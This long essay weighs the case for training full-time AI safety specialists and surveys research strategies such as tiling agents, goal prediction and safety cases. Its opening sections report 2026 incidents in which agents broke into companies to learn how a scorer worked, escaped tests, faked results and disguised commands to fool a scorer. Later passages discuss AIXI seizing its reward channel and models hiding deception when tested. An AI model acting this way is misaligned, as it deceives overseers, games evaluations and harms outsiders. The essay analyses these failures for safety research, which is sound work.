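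OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety tests, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Extrapolating from the earlier models would therefore have given the wrong forecast. GPT-6.1 Astra did improve in one respect, because it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems). The two changes may be connected, since OpenAI found in the Hugging Face case that its models rarely gave up and often turned to forbidden methods as they kept trying.

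If a model can tell that it is being tested, that casts less doubt on a bad result like this one than on a good one. A model might hide deception during a test to appear trustworthy, but it would usually have no reason to fake deception. The main exception is a test that resembles a game, where a model may do things it would refuse to do if the consequences seemed real.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because tests predicted that it would mislead users. The company didn't need to know which users, or about what. Its earlier decision on GPT-6 Astra was similar. In August OpenAI said that its tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). However, nobody can check how accurate the forecast about GPT-6.1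 Astra was, because shelving the model prevented the predicted behaviour.

### What the incident record leaves out

A list of incidents can't show how often predictions about AI systems fail, because journalists report that an agent broke into a company but not that millions of others did what their developers expected. To work that out, researchers would also need the number of uneventful runs, which few organizations other than Anthropic and AISI publish.

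The number of incidents is uncertain too. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested that claim, and IBTimes UK notes that it does not mean 80 attacks succeeded. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures differ so widely that the sources must be counting different things.

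Some incidents may never become known. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic looked for such incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its own, and by September it had found a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

People also blame AI for things it didn't do. In November 2026 a series of technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator. The US homeland security secretary said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigations instead pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

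No one appears to have compared the agents in these incidents with people in the same situation, either. To show that the agents were less predictable, researchers would need to give human security testers the same tasks, misleading instructions and open connection, and count how many attacked outsiders. Human testers would know that they could go to prison, which would probably make them more cautious and easier to predict.

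None of these systems is a superintelligence, and once investigators had the records, they could understand what the agents had done. In the terms used for chess programs, the agents found strategies that people had not thought of but could recognise afterwards. This was still difficult, because Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions by appearing to run one command while running another. The examples they saw were small in scale, and the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. A more capable system that set out to fool human investigators might leave them with a record they could not trust.

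## The case for full-time safety researchers

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all employed full-time safety staff in the summer of 2026, and all three misjudged what their agents would do. Anyone who wants to train more such specialists years in advance therefore has to explain what they would add. Yudkowsky's two main texts on the subject give different reasons for training them, and only the earlier one relies much on the claim that AI is hard to predict.

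### The argument of 2008

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter uses unpredictability to explain why untrained people would do badly. They would guess what an AI will do by consulting their own minds, which may fail on a mind unlike theirs. But the chapter's reasons for full-time training don't depend on AI being hard to predict. Yudkowsky writes that much of the necessary knowledge already exists but is scattered across decision theory, probability theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and several other fields. No curriculum combined them, so no large group of researchers was ready to start. He concluded from Hayes's ten-year rule that training had to start early.

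Yudkowsky preferred multi-year grants over a crash programme. The grants would go to young scientists who had become interested in Friendly AI without being paid to. He expected that if the Gates Foundation suddenly offered $100 million for Friendly AI research, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to fit, and the result would be "a mess of false solutions". One can therefore accept his case for early training and still oppose spending a lot of money early.

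### A program that only gives advice

The later text answers criticism from Karnofsky. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained in 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The institute's executive director read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing.

One complaint was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, and ignored the possibility of a "tool". Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user then decides whether to take it. He imagined a much more capable program that would do the same for any question:

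1. Work out from the user's question what would count as a good result.
2. Predict the outcome of each possible action and score it.
3. Display the best action and its likely consequences, then stop.

Such a program would have no goal of its own, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to deceive anyone. If he was right, people might not need a theory of how to give an AI agent good goals, and specialists in that theory would be working on the wrong problem.

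Yudkowsky replied by asking how each step would work. No program can score every possible action, and even a route planner uses shortcuts that usually find a good route without checking every one. He compared harder problems to Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check a solution by turning the faces, but by his account researchers took 30 years to establish that some positions need 20 moves and to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A program that outdid people on such problems would have to do original research and write its own software. Its advice would then depend on both what the user wanted and which plans its methods happened to find.

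Displaying the answer is also difficult. Deep Blue could advise a player to move a pawn, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers of an advisory program might therefore reward it for giving users accurate beliefs about the consequences. A reader of Karnofsky's post described how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program tells him that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and eliminates the disease at no cost.

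Other scoring rules also have faults. If the designers reward good outcomes regardless of what the user believes, the program may lie to get the user to bring one about. If they reward the user's happiness, it may talk the user into taking drugs.

Yudkowsky claimed that finding these failures takes practice in reading a formal design and working out what it would do in the world, though he did not claim that any one of them was certain. His best example was AIXI, a mathematical description by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter of an ideal agent that maximises its reward. A specialist who reads the equations notices, as a casual reader might not, that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the channel that delivers it than by doing what its users want. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter came to accept this after talking to the institute's staff.

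That is an outcome prediction, because the specialist can say that AIXI would try to seize the channel but not how. The 2012 argument therefore works only if people with the right training can partly predict a superintelligence. If nobody could predict anything about it, training specialists to examine designs would be pointless.

The argument applies less well to language models. Specialists can study the equations that define AIXI, but nobody has written down a language model's goals, so specialists today have to rely much more on experiments. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, behaved somewhat like the agent in the AIXI prediction. People who studied idealised designs had identified a real type of failure, although OpenAI could not tell from their work when or how it would happen.

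Yudkowsky added that building a safe adviser and building a safe agent would require nearly the same skills, because both systems need a model of the world and some way of identifying what the user wants. He argued that a machine-learning expert who can optimise an orange company's sales can do the same for a banana company. This is plausible, but it does not show that his institute had people with those skills.

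Tools have also turned out to be easy to make into agents. In a conversation with Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute, pointed out that a trivial "master" program could repeatedly ask the adviser what to do and then do it (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). His example was a program that asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Developers have since made agents in much this way, by connecting language models to computers and letting them run commands. Karnofsky was right that a very capable program could be an adviser, but companies had strong reasons to let it act as well.

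### Work done too early

In another objection, Karnofsky wrote that complex plans of any kind usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. In the 2011 conversation, he compared building safety tools for an AI that did not yet exist to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, raised a deeper doubt in the same conversation. Tallinn had compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what people expected, and that their attempts to defuse it might set it off. He thought the most likely possibility was that the institute's concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to what actually happened.

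Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He compared the situation to having a fatal illness, where even research with poor prospects is better than doing nothing. The comparison is a good answer to the worry that early work will be useless, but a poor one to Amodei's worry that it could do harm, because a patient with a fatal illness still has reason to refuse a treatment that might kill him sooner.

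Unpredictability is a reason against starting safety research early, because the harder a superintelligence is to predict, the more likely it is that work done years beforehand will concern the wrong kind of system. Anyone who cites unpredictability as the reason for early research must therefore explain why that research would still be relevant.

Yudkowsky's chapter tried to answer the objection that the work was premature. He asked how long the people who say this have studied the question, since nobody knows enough science to be sure what it cannot yet do. He also noted that a problem remains even when researchers can't make progress on it, so they should find out what would help them do so. Both replies are fair and support looking for a useful project, but they do not show that one exists.

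The economist Robin Hanson makes the most general version of the objection. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he asks what would have happened if people in the year 1000 had set up a field to study nuclear war or police invasions of privacy. He thinks people should build a field only shortly before they need it, because by then they know more about the problem and have more resources to spend on it.

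Hanson allows one main exception, which he calls "foom". In this scenario, a small team's AI improves itself so quickly that within hours or months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. There would be no time to react, so people would have to do the safety work beforehand. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he argues that the possibility of foom is the main reason for society to worry about AI risk early. He considers foom much less likely than Yudkowsky does.

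Hanson's doubts rest on the history of innovation, which is mostly many small improvements by many people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team planned to use its tools to build better tools, yet it never got far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart could improve how people edited text but not their brains, whereas an AI could improve the part of itself that does the thinking.

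*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* replies that foom is not the only reason to start, because the warning signs that would justify the work may already have appeared. That reply is stronger now than when Hanson gave the interview. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which is much harder to believe now that AI agents can do hours of skilled work and break into companies. But his rule, which is to compare how long a field takes to build with how much time is left, can still be right even if his forecast was wrong. If little time is left, the rule implies that people should build the field now.

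### When an early start pays

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous system will arrive in year 10, clear warning of it will come in year 7, and specialists take five years to train. Those who start training at the warning will finish in year 12, two years too late, so someone has to start by year 5.

Starting early has a drawback, because nobody yet knows what the system will be like. Let *q* be the probability that the early work is still relevant when the system arrives. Let *c* be the cost of the early start, as a share of the benefit of having relevant specialists ready in time. If specialists who arrive late are worth nothing, the early start has an expected gain of *q* − *c*, and it pays when

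*q* > *c*

Now suppose training takes only one year. People who start at the warning are ready in year 8. They have two years to work, and they know what kind of system they are dealing with. An early start can then only add to what they achieve. If it would add a fifth of the original benefit, its expected gain is 0.2*q* − *c*, and it pays when

*q* > 5*c*

| Cost of early start, as a share of the benefit | Five-year training: pays if *q* is above | One-year training: pays if *q* is above |
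|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | never |

Starting early can be worthwhile when training is slow, even if the work will probably turn out to be irrelevant. When training is fast, early work is worthwhile only if it takes few resources or is very likely to stay relevant.

Specialists who studied the wrong kind of system can also retrain. If that takes less than three years, they will be ready in time even if their early work is useless. In the five-year case, an early start is then worthwhile at almost any *q*, provided that the benefit exceeds the combined cost of training and retraining. This favours giving people broad skills over preparing them for one design.

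Nobody knows when superintelligent AI will arrive, so someone has to keep paying the specialists until it does. If this costs 0.5% of the benefit each year, the total reaches 5% after ten years and 100% after 200, at which point Hanson's objection would be decisive. He also points out that people could invest the money and spend it later. At a return of 5% a year, it would double in about 14 years. But a larger budget in year 7 would not help if beginners still needed five years of training, unless it could speed up that training or attract people who already had most of the skills.

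The length of training therefore matters, and it depends on the job. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that bring outsiders into AI research, most of which require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. One of them, the Anthropic Residency, lasts from six weeks to six months, but it is for established technical leaders with years of experience. A good programmer may well learn to run useful safety experiments within a year. Learning to recognise that a whole line of research rests on a mistake probably takes much longer.

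### Leaving it to the developers

In most industries, the people who build a product also do much of the work of making it safe. Hanson thinks the same could be true of AI. A company that loses control of its system loses its investment and may have to compensate others, so it has good reason to be careful. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he gives the example of a taxi firm whose AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers. The firm would soon notice and replace the AI. He adds that detailed knowledge of how a system does its job has usually been the key to controlling it, and developers have that knowledge.

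The taxi firm notices because it suffers from the failure. The Hugging Face attack harmed another company instead, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue despite a warning. Hanson would address harm to bystanders through legal liability, backed by insurance. That could make developers much more careful about damage they can pay for, but it gives less protection against damage that no company or insurer could pay for, or that leaves nobody to make a claim.

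Cryptography is a useful comparison. In the discussion that followed Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky asked for examples of existing software that developers had needed to prove safe first because building and testing it had not been enough. A reader suggested cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation software. Developers who invent their own encryption often get it wrong without noticing, because the program still encrypts and decrypts messages correctly and its weakness appears only when a skilled attacker looks for it. Another reader pointed out that even encryption with a valid proof can fail, for example when an attacker learns the key by timing the computer's calculations.

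An AI system may have similar flaws that ordinary tests miss, which is a good reason to have some people look for them full time. These researchers need developers' detailed knowledge, so the two groups should not be kept apart.

### How well experts have predicted AI

Specialists are worth paying for only if they know something others do not, and the record of AI forecasting is discouraging. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

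A standard deviation measures how much forecasters disagree, so these figures don't show that experts and non-experts were equally accurate. But when experts disagree by decades, most of them must be badly wrong. Their answers also depend on how the question is asked. Hanson mentions a survey in which AI researchers expected computers to be able to do almost everything much sooner than they expected most people to lose their jobs.

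Some of the best-qualified forecasters of AI have been among the least accurate. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, included leading researchers in computing and information theory. They expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no apparent background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that such optimism would fade, partly because human language is so ambiguous. Armstrong and colleagues remark that, by any reasonable measure, the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus.

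However, these people were mostly forecasting when AI would arrive, and safety specialists mainly need to predict what a given system will do. Armstrong and colleagues cite research by James Shanteau, which found that experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique tasks without it. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is a unique task, and the feedback comes decades later, if at all. A researcher who predicts how a language model will respond to further training can find out within days whether they were right, then try again with another model. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers when they discovered it, but they have since learned to forecast which questions will bring it out.

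Specialists can probably become good at predicting the systems they work with, but nobody can practise on a superintelligence before one exists. Yudkowsky himself claims only "loose, qualitative conclusions" about events without precedent. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found Omohundro's paper on basic AI drives much better as a warning of what AI systems could do than as a statement of what they must do. Testers can still use such a warning to decide what to look for.

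The incidents of 2026 show that specialists can be badly surprised, but they don't show whether other people would have predicted any better. To find out, researchers could describe tests to safety specialists, other AI developers and members of the public before running them, and ask each group how likely various kinds of misbehaviour were. If the specialists' average surprise was no lower than the other groups', this part of the case for them would be much weaker.

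### Letting AI systems do the research

Karnofsky predicted in 2012 that a sufficiently capable tool could help so much with safety research that it would make all earlier work "moot". His prediction no longer seems far-fetched. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* cites studies suggesting that AI can already outperform people at finding vulnerabilities in models. If AI systems will soon do most safety research, training more people to do it could be a waste.

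Some researchers think people will still have something to add. Rishub Jain, formerly of Google, helped start Sampura Research, a nonprofit that has raised $6.5 million to build a "judge" for AI systems. The judge would combine AI with human reviewers, for instance by consulting a person when the AI is unsure. Jain and his co-founder plan to compare it with AI-only judges and with human reviewers, which should show where human reviewers improve the result, at least for the models available at the time.

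Whether people can rely on AI for this research depends on whether they can check the results. If an AI system reports a flaw in a model, a person can often confirm it by reproducing the failure, but there is nothing to reproduce if the system reports that no serious flaws remain. Yudkowsky made a related point about asking an AI system which AI people should build. Deep Blue's programmers could trust it to find moves they did not know because they understood the work it was doing. It is much less clear how anyone could write a program that reliably answers deep questions about values without already knowing what a correct answer looks like.

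Wijk and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem when investigating the Hugging Face attack, because they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. The problem would be worse if the AI doing the research had reason to mislead the people relying on it.

In the illustration, automation would let people do far more research in the three years after the warning, which is a reason to wait. But someone would still have to decide what the AI systems should investigate and whether to believe them. If it takes five years to learn to do that well, those people have to start learning before the warning. So automation may greatly reduce the number of specialists needed, but some would still have to train early.

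### How many people do this work

No reliable count of safety researchers exists, partly because people disagree on who qualifies. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online compilation, puts the number of full-time workers in 2025 at about 1,100, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and policy. That figure covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. The compilation also reports an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that several thousand people work on major risks from AI, including those at universities and large AI companies.

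Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported in March 2026 that the research firm Glass.ai had identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. It used a broad definition that included temporary fellows, but it probably missed people whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low but gave none of their own. Anthropic added that safety work was part of all its key teams. The count may overlap with the figure of 1,100, so adding the two could count some people twice.

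Chinese research may be growing as well. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two months are too few to establish a trend, and a count of papers does not show how many people work full-time on safety.

Funding figures are even less complete. Longterm Wiki puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024, which leaves out spending by companies and governments. It also puts the cost of bringing one person into the field through a training programme at $5,000 to $40,000. At that rate, training 1,000 more people would cost $5 million to $40 million, though their salaries would soon cost far more.

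These are small sums by the standards of the AI industry. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a report in *The Economist* that 29 new AI laboratories had raised a total of $23 billion. Of that, $8 billion went to Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligent AI. Nobody outside the company can say how much of its money pays for safety research, because it is also trying to build the superintelligence.

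Much of the money for safety also depends on the success of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, names Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading laboratories as funders, and suspects that all of them would lose heavily if AI companies' valuations collapsed. A commenter on a draft suggested that this might not matter, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI stalled. That may be true if progress stops for good, but if it only pauses, the field could lose people who took years to train and then need them again.

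### If superintelligence is no harder to predict than people

If people can predict a superintelligence about as well as they predict each other, the argument that ordinary intuition would mislead us about it would be much weaker. People without special training could then do more of the testing, and researchers would have less reason to work on prediction for its own sake.

The argument based on how long it takes to train people would not change, because it depends on how hard the subject is and how much warning there will be. The argument that specialists can tell from a design what it would do would be stronger, since there would be more for them to find out. Early work would also be more likely to stay relevant, so *q* in the illustration would be higher and an early start would be worthwhile at a higher cost.

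A superintelligent AI would not be safe to leave alone even if it were as predictable as a person. Societies pay auditors, detectives and prison officers to deal full-time with people, even though human minds are the kind we know best. A superintelligence as predictable as a trusted employee would need at least as much attention, because a rare failure could do far more damage.

Most of the argument for full-time specialists therefore still holds, though it never supported a particular number of them. It depends on the risk being serious, on training taking longer than the warning time allows, and on specialists' skills still applying to the system that is eventually built. Greater unpredictability would make the risk more serious and might shorten the warning time, but it would also make early work less likely to apply to that system. The argument would be stronger if its supporters showed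 that specialists can already predict today's systems better than other people can.

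## Which research to do when exact prediction is out of reach

If safety specialists can't foresee everything a superintelligence would do, they have five main strategies to choose from. Each relies on predicting something other than exact actions, and can fail if that prediction is wrong.

### Proving things about a successor

People may create a superintelligence indirectly, by building a system of roughly human ability that designs a more capable system or rewrites its own code until it becomes superintelligent. The first system then has to judge whether its successor is safe. By Vinge's Principle, it can't do this by working out everything the successor would do.

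*Vingean reflection* is Arbital's name for reasoning about a thinking system whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict. A chess player does something similar when she decides to think for another minute. She can't predict what her thoughts will be, but she expects them to help her win.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a mathematical treatment in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the new name of the Singularity Institute. They studied "tiling" agents, which build successors much like themselves, as a tile repeats across a floor. In this work, the successor's actions appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every". The first agent doesn't try to prove that its successor will move a bishop. It tries to prove that for every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then *b* achieves the goal. This covers actions the first agent has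 never thought of. The proof might go like this:

1. The successor takes an action only after proving that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So whatever action the successor takes will achieve the goal.

Step 2 causes trouble when both agents use the same axioms and rules of proof, T. The first agent then has to prove, for every statement P, that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, if T can prove this about a particular P, it can also prove P itself. An agent that could prove it about every statement could therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. So a consistent agent of this kind can't prove that a successor with the same proof system is trustworthy, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

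An agent may be able to justify activating a successor with a weaker proof system, but that successor could then approve only something weaker still. If the first agent has ten extra axioms and each generation has to give one up, the chain would have to stop after ten generations, although the aim was for each generation to be more capable than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports two known ways to build an endless chain in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. A simpler option is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to find proofs.

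Trusting a successor too much causes a different failure. In a chain of agents that all want a button pressed eventually, each can reason that it doesn't need to press the button because a later agent will. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that agents reasoning this way may never press it. One suggested remedy is to give them goals that very late actions barely affect, so that pressing the button extremely late would be hardly better than never pressing it.

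Critics also doubt that proofs are relevant to modern AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares accept that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs. But in the paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they defend proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available, and a model that might lead to insights about more realistic systems.

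*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) moves closer to realistic systems by studying agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

One of their examples shows why an agent might not trust its own future self. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, planning to pay gains the agent $45 on average (½ × $100 − ½ × $10). Once the coin has landed heads, paying would only lose it $10, so an agent that follows a standard decision theory refuses. If it foresaw this, it would want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay. An agent that follows updateless decision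 theory does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays without having to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under severe assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even if it doesn't know exactly what it will do later. One assumption is that each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. Another is that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that it almost violates the principle they set out to respect.

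*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, posted on a personal website, claims to weaken this assumption by allowing an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. Even if the proof is correct, the agent could still make serious mistakes. If it erred badly on its 10th, 100th and 1,000th decisions, and so on, its average error would still approach zero, but any one of those mistakes could remove a safeguard.

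The theorem also doesn't show that the agent is safe to begin with, since an agent with a harmful goal could satisfy the assumptions and preserve that goal. Demski and colleagues hope that similar theorems will eventually help people decide when to trust an AI, but they describe their results as sketches that are a long way from practical advice.

Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes letting a program modify itself only if each change comes with a proof that it preserves specified properties. This could work well for properties that engineers can state exactly, such as never writing to a certain file. It would help much less if they stated the wrong property. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a system's true performance can fall while its score on an imperfect measure rises, even if its goals never change.

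This line of research will have failed if its theorems still need assumptions that no real system can meet. It could also fail in practice if a system that appeared to meet the assumptions removed its own safeguards.

### Predicting goals instead of actions

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written its goal into the program. In an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that safety researchers can't take such knowledge for granted.

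Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider three things people might mean by a system's goal. It might be a summary of the system's behaviour, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. Nobody could then know the goal without first predicting the behaviour. It might be something the system learned in training, but observers can easily be wrong about what it learned. A robot that learned to find the red square in a maze might start painting the ground red once it had some paint. Or it might be something written in by hand. They accept that knowing such a goal would solve the problem, but they see no prospect of engineers writing one into the kinds of system likely to reach general intelligence.

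Knowing a system's goal would be useful, but someone has to find it first, which is a good objection to anyone who assumes the goal is already known. Looking for the goal isn't necessarily circular, because interpretability research might reveal a learned goal before the system acts on it, though it can't yet do so reliably.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* adds that people need to know the goal more precisely as systems become more capable. To see why, suppose a town has 50 hectares of housing and 50 of parks, and its residents' welfare is the square root of the housing area plus the square root of the park area. An AI planner optimizes only for housing.

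| Park land the planner can convert | Residents' welfare | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.14 | 0 |
| 10 hectares | 14.07 | 0.07 |
| 40 hectares | 12.65 | 1.49 |
| 50 hectares | 10.00 | 4.14 |

The planner has the same goal in every row, but when it can convert five times as much land, it does nearly 60 times as much damage. Someone who thought its goal was the residents' welfare would hardly notice the error in the second row, but in the last row the town would lose all its parks as a result.

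In this example, the damage depends on how much the planner can change. A more intelligent planner might find ways to convert land that nobody had authorised, but people can limit the damage by giving it less power. They might also build a system that lets them correct its goal, so they don't have to get it exactly right the first time. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty* replies that they would still have to predict the goal, only over several rounds. That is true, but several attempts are much better than one, as long as the system keeps accepting corrections.

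The essay also argues that goals become harder to predict, because a more intelligent agent has a better model of the world and its value function depends on that model. This seems to confuse the agent's value function with its goal. A value function estimates how well the agent will do from a given situation. As a chess program improves, its estimates may become harder for people to reproduce, but its goal is still to win. People may therefore struggle to predict which situations a more intelligent agent will prefer as means to its goal, but it doesn't follow that its final goal is harder to identify.

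Researchers can test methods for finding a model's goals by training a model to pursue a secret goal and asking another team to discover it. If the team often confidently names the wrong goal, its methods aren't ready for a system whose goal nobody knows. Success would be weaker evidence, because a goal that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

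### Choosing systems that people can forecast

Developers could also give up some performance for more predictable behaviour. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, argues that predictability should take priority over performance. Under this strategy, people need to foresee whether a system's output will be correct, safe or otherwise acceptable, but not exactly what it will be.

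A less capable system may be the better choice if its failures are easier to predict. Suppose a company can choose between two systems to do 100 tasks. System A fails on 10, and nobody can tell in advance which. System B fails on 20, but a forecaster flags 25 tasks as risky, including 19 of those 20. If people do the flagged tasks themselves, they can give B the other 75 and expect one failure. With A, they would have to check all 100 tasks or accept 10 failures. A well-calibrated forecaster would also be less surprised by B, averaging about 0.28 bits of surprise per task compared with 0.47 for A.

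The company can test the forecasts by recording them before the system runs and scoring them afterwards. It should also record how severe the failures were, since a forecaster could get a good average score while missing the one failure that mattered. It should measure the system's performance as well as its predictability, since a useless system can be perfectly predictable.

Researchers can already forecast a language model's training loss and, less accurately, how often it will give rare harmful answers. But forecasts made for one set of users may fail for another, and a model that recognises a test may behave more predictably during it than in ordinary use.

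Scoring is also a slow way to judge forecasts of very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a daily chance of 1 in 10,000 and another gives it 1 in a million. After 1,000 days without a catastrophe, their total scores would differ by only about 0.14 bits, which is almost no evidence about who is right. A catastrophe would separate them clearly, but too late to prevent it. Forecasters therefore need to predict more common warning signs, such as attempts to get around a restriction, and show that these signs are related to the catastrophe.

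If forecasts became less accurate with each generation of models, that would be a clear sign that the strategy was failing. Developers would have to make the forecasts before seeing the new models' results, because it is easy to find a pattern that fits results already known.

### Small steps with a written safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Some countries already require them from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. OpenAI took up the idea for AI in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). If developers wrote a new case before each increase in capability, they would need to predict only the next system, and they could base that prediction partly on the previous one.

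Suppose a company wants to show that training a new agent won't cause serious harm to outsiders. It estimates a 1% chance that the agent gets out of its test environment, a 5% chance that monitoring then misses it, and a 10% chance that an unnoticed agent does serious damage. If these chances are independent, the total risk is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000. But an agent that is capable enough to get out may also be capable enough to evade monitoring and do damage. If it always managed both once it was out, the risk would be 1 in 100, which is 200 times higher. A written case helps because it shows outsiders where the company has assumed independence, and they can then look for a reason why the safeguards might fail together. It can't protect against a route that neither the company nor its critics have thought of.

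Taking smaller steps reduces the total risk only if people learn something from one step that makes the next one safer, or if they notice trouble early enough to go back. Without either, if each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. With 100 steps half the size, each with an independent 0.5% chance, it is still about 39%.

They also have to choose a relevant measure of the size of a step, because a small increase in computing power might produce a large change in behaviour. A new version can also be worse than its predecessor, as GPT-6.1 Astra was on some safety tests. A safety case therefore has to include tests of the new model itself.

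Some developers hope to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty* objects that nobody knows whether safety research will speed up faster than the problem grows. Tests of a new model may reveal a dangerous ability without showing how to make the model safe. This is a fair criticism of any plan that assumes a solution will arrive in time, but it is less serious for a company prepared to stop when it can't write a convincing case that its model is safe.

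A safety case has failed if one of its important assumptions proves false once the system is in use, even if luck prevents any harm. If reviewers kept finding such errors, and each came as a surprise, developers would have good reason to doubt that one system was an adequate guide to the next.

### Slowing down or not building

The proof that Yampolskiy gives doesn't establish his conclusion that fully safe AI is impossible. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer another argument, which they call the self-prediction argument:

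1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out.
2. If a simple procedure could predict whether a highly intelligent system would act safely, the system could apply the procedure to itself.
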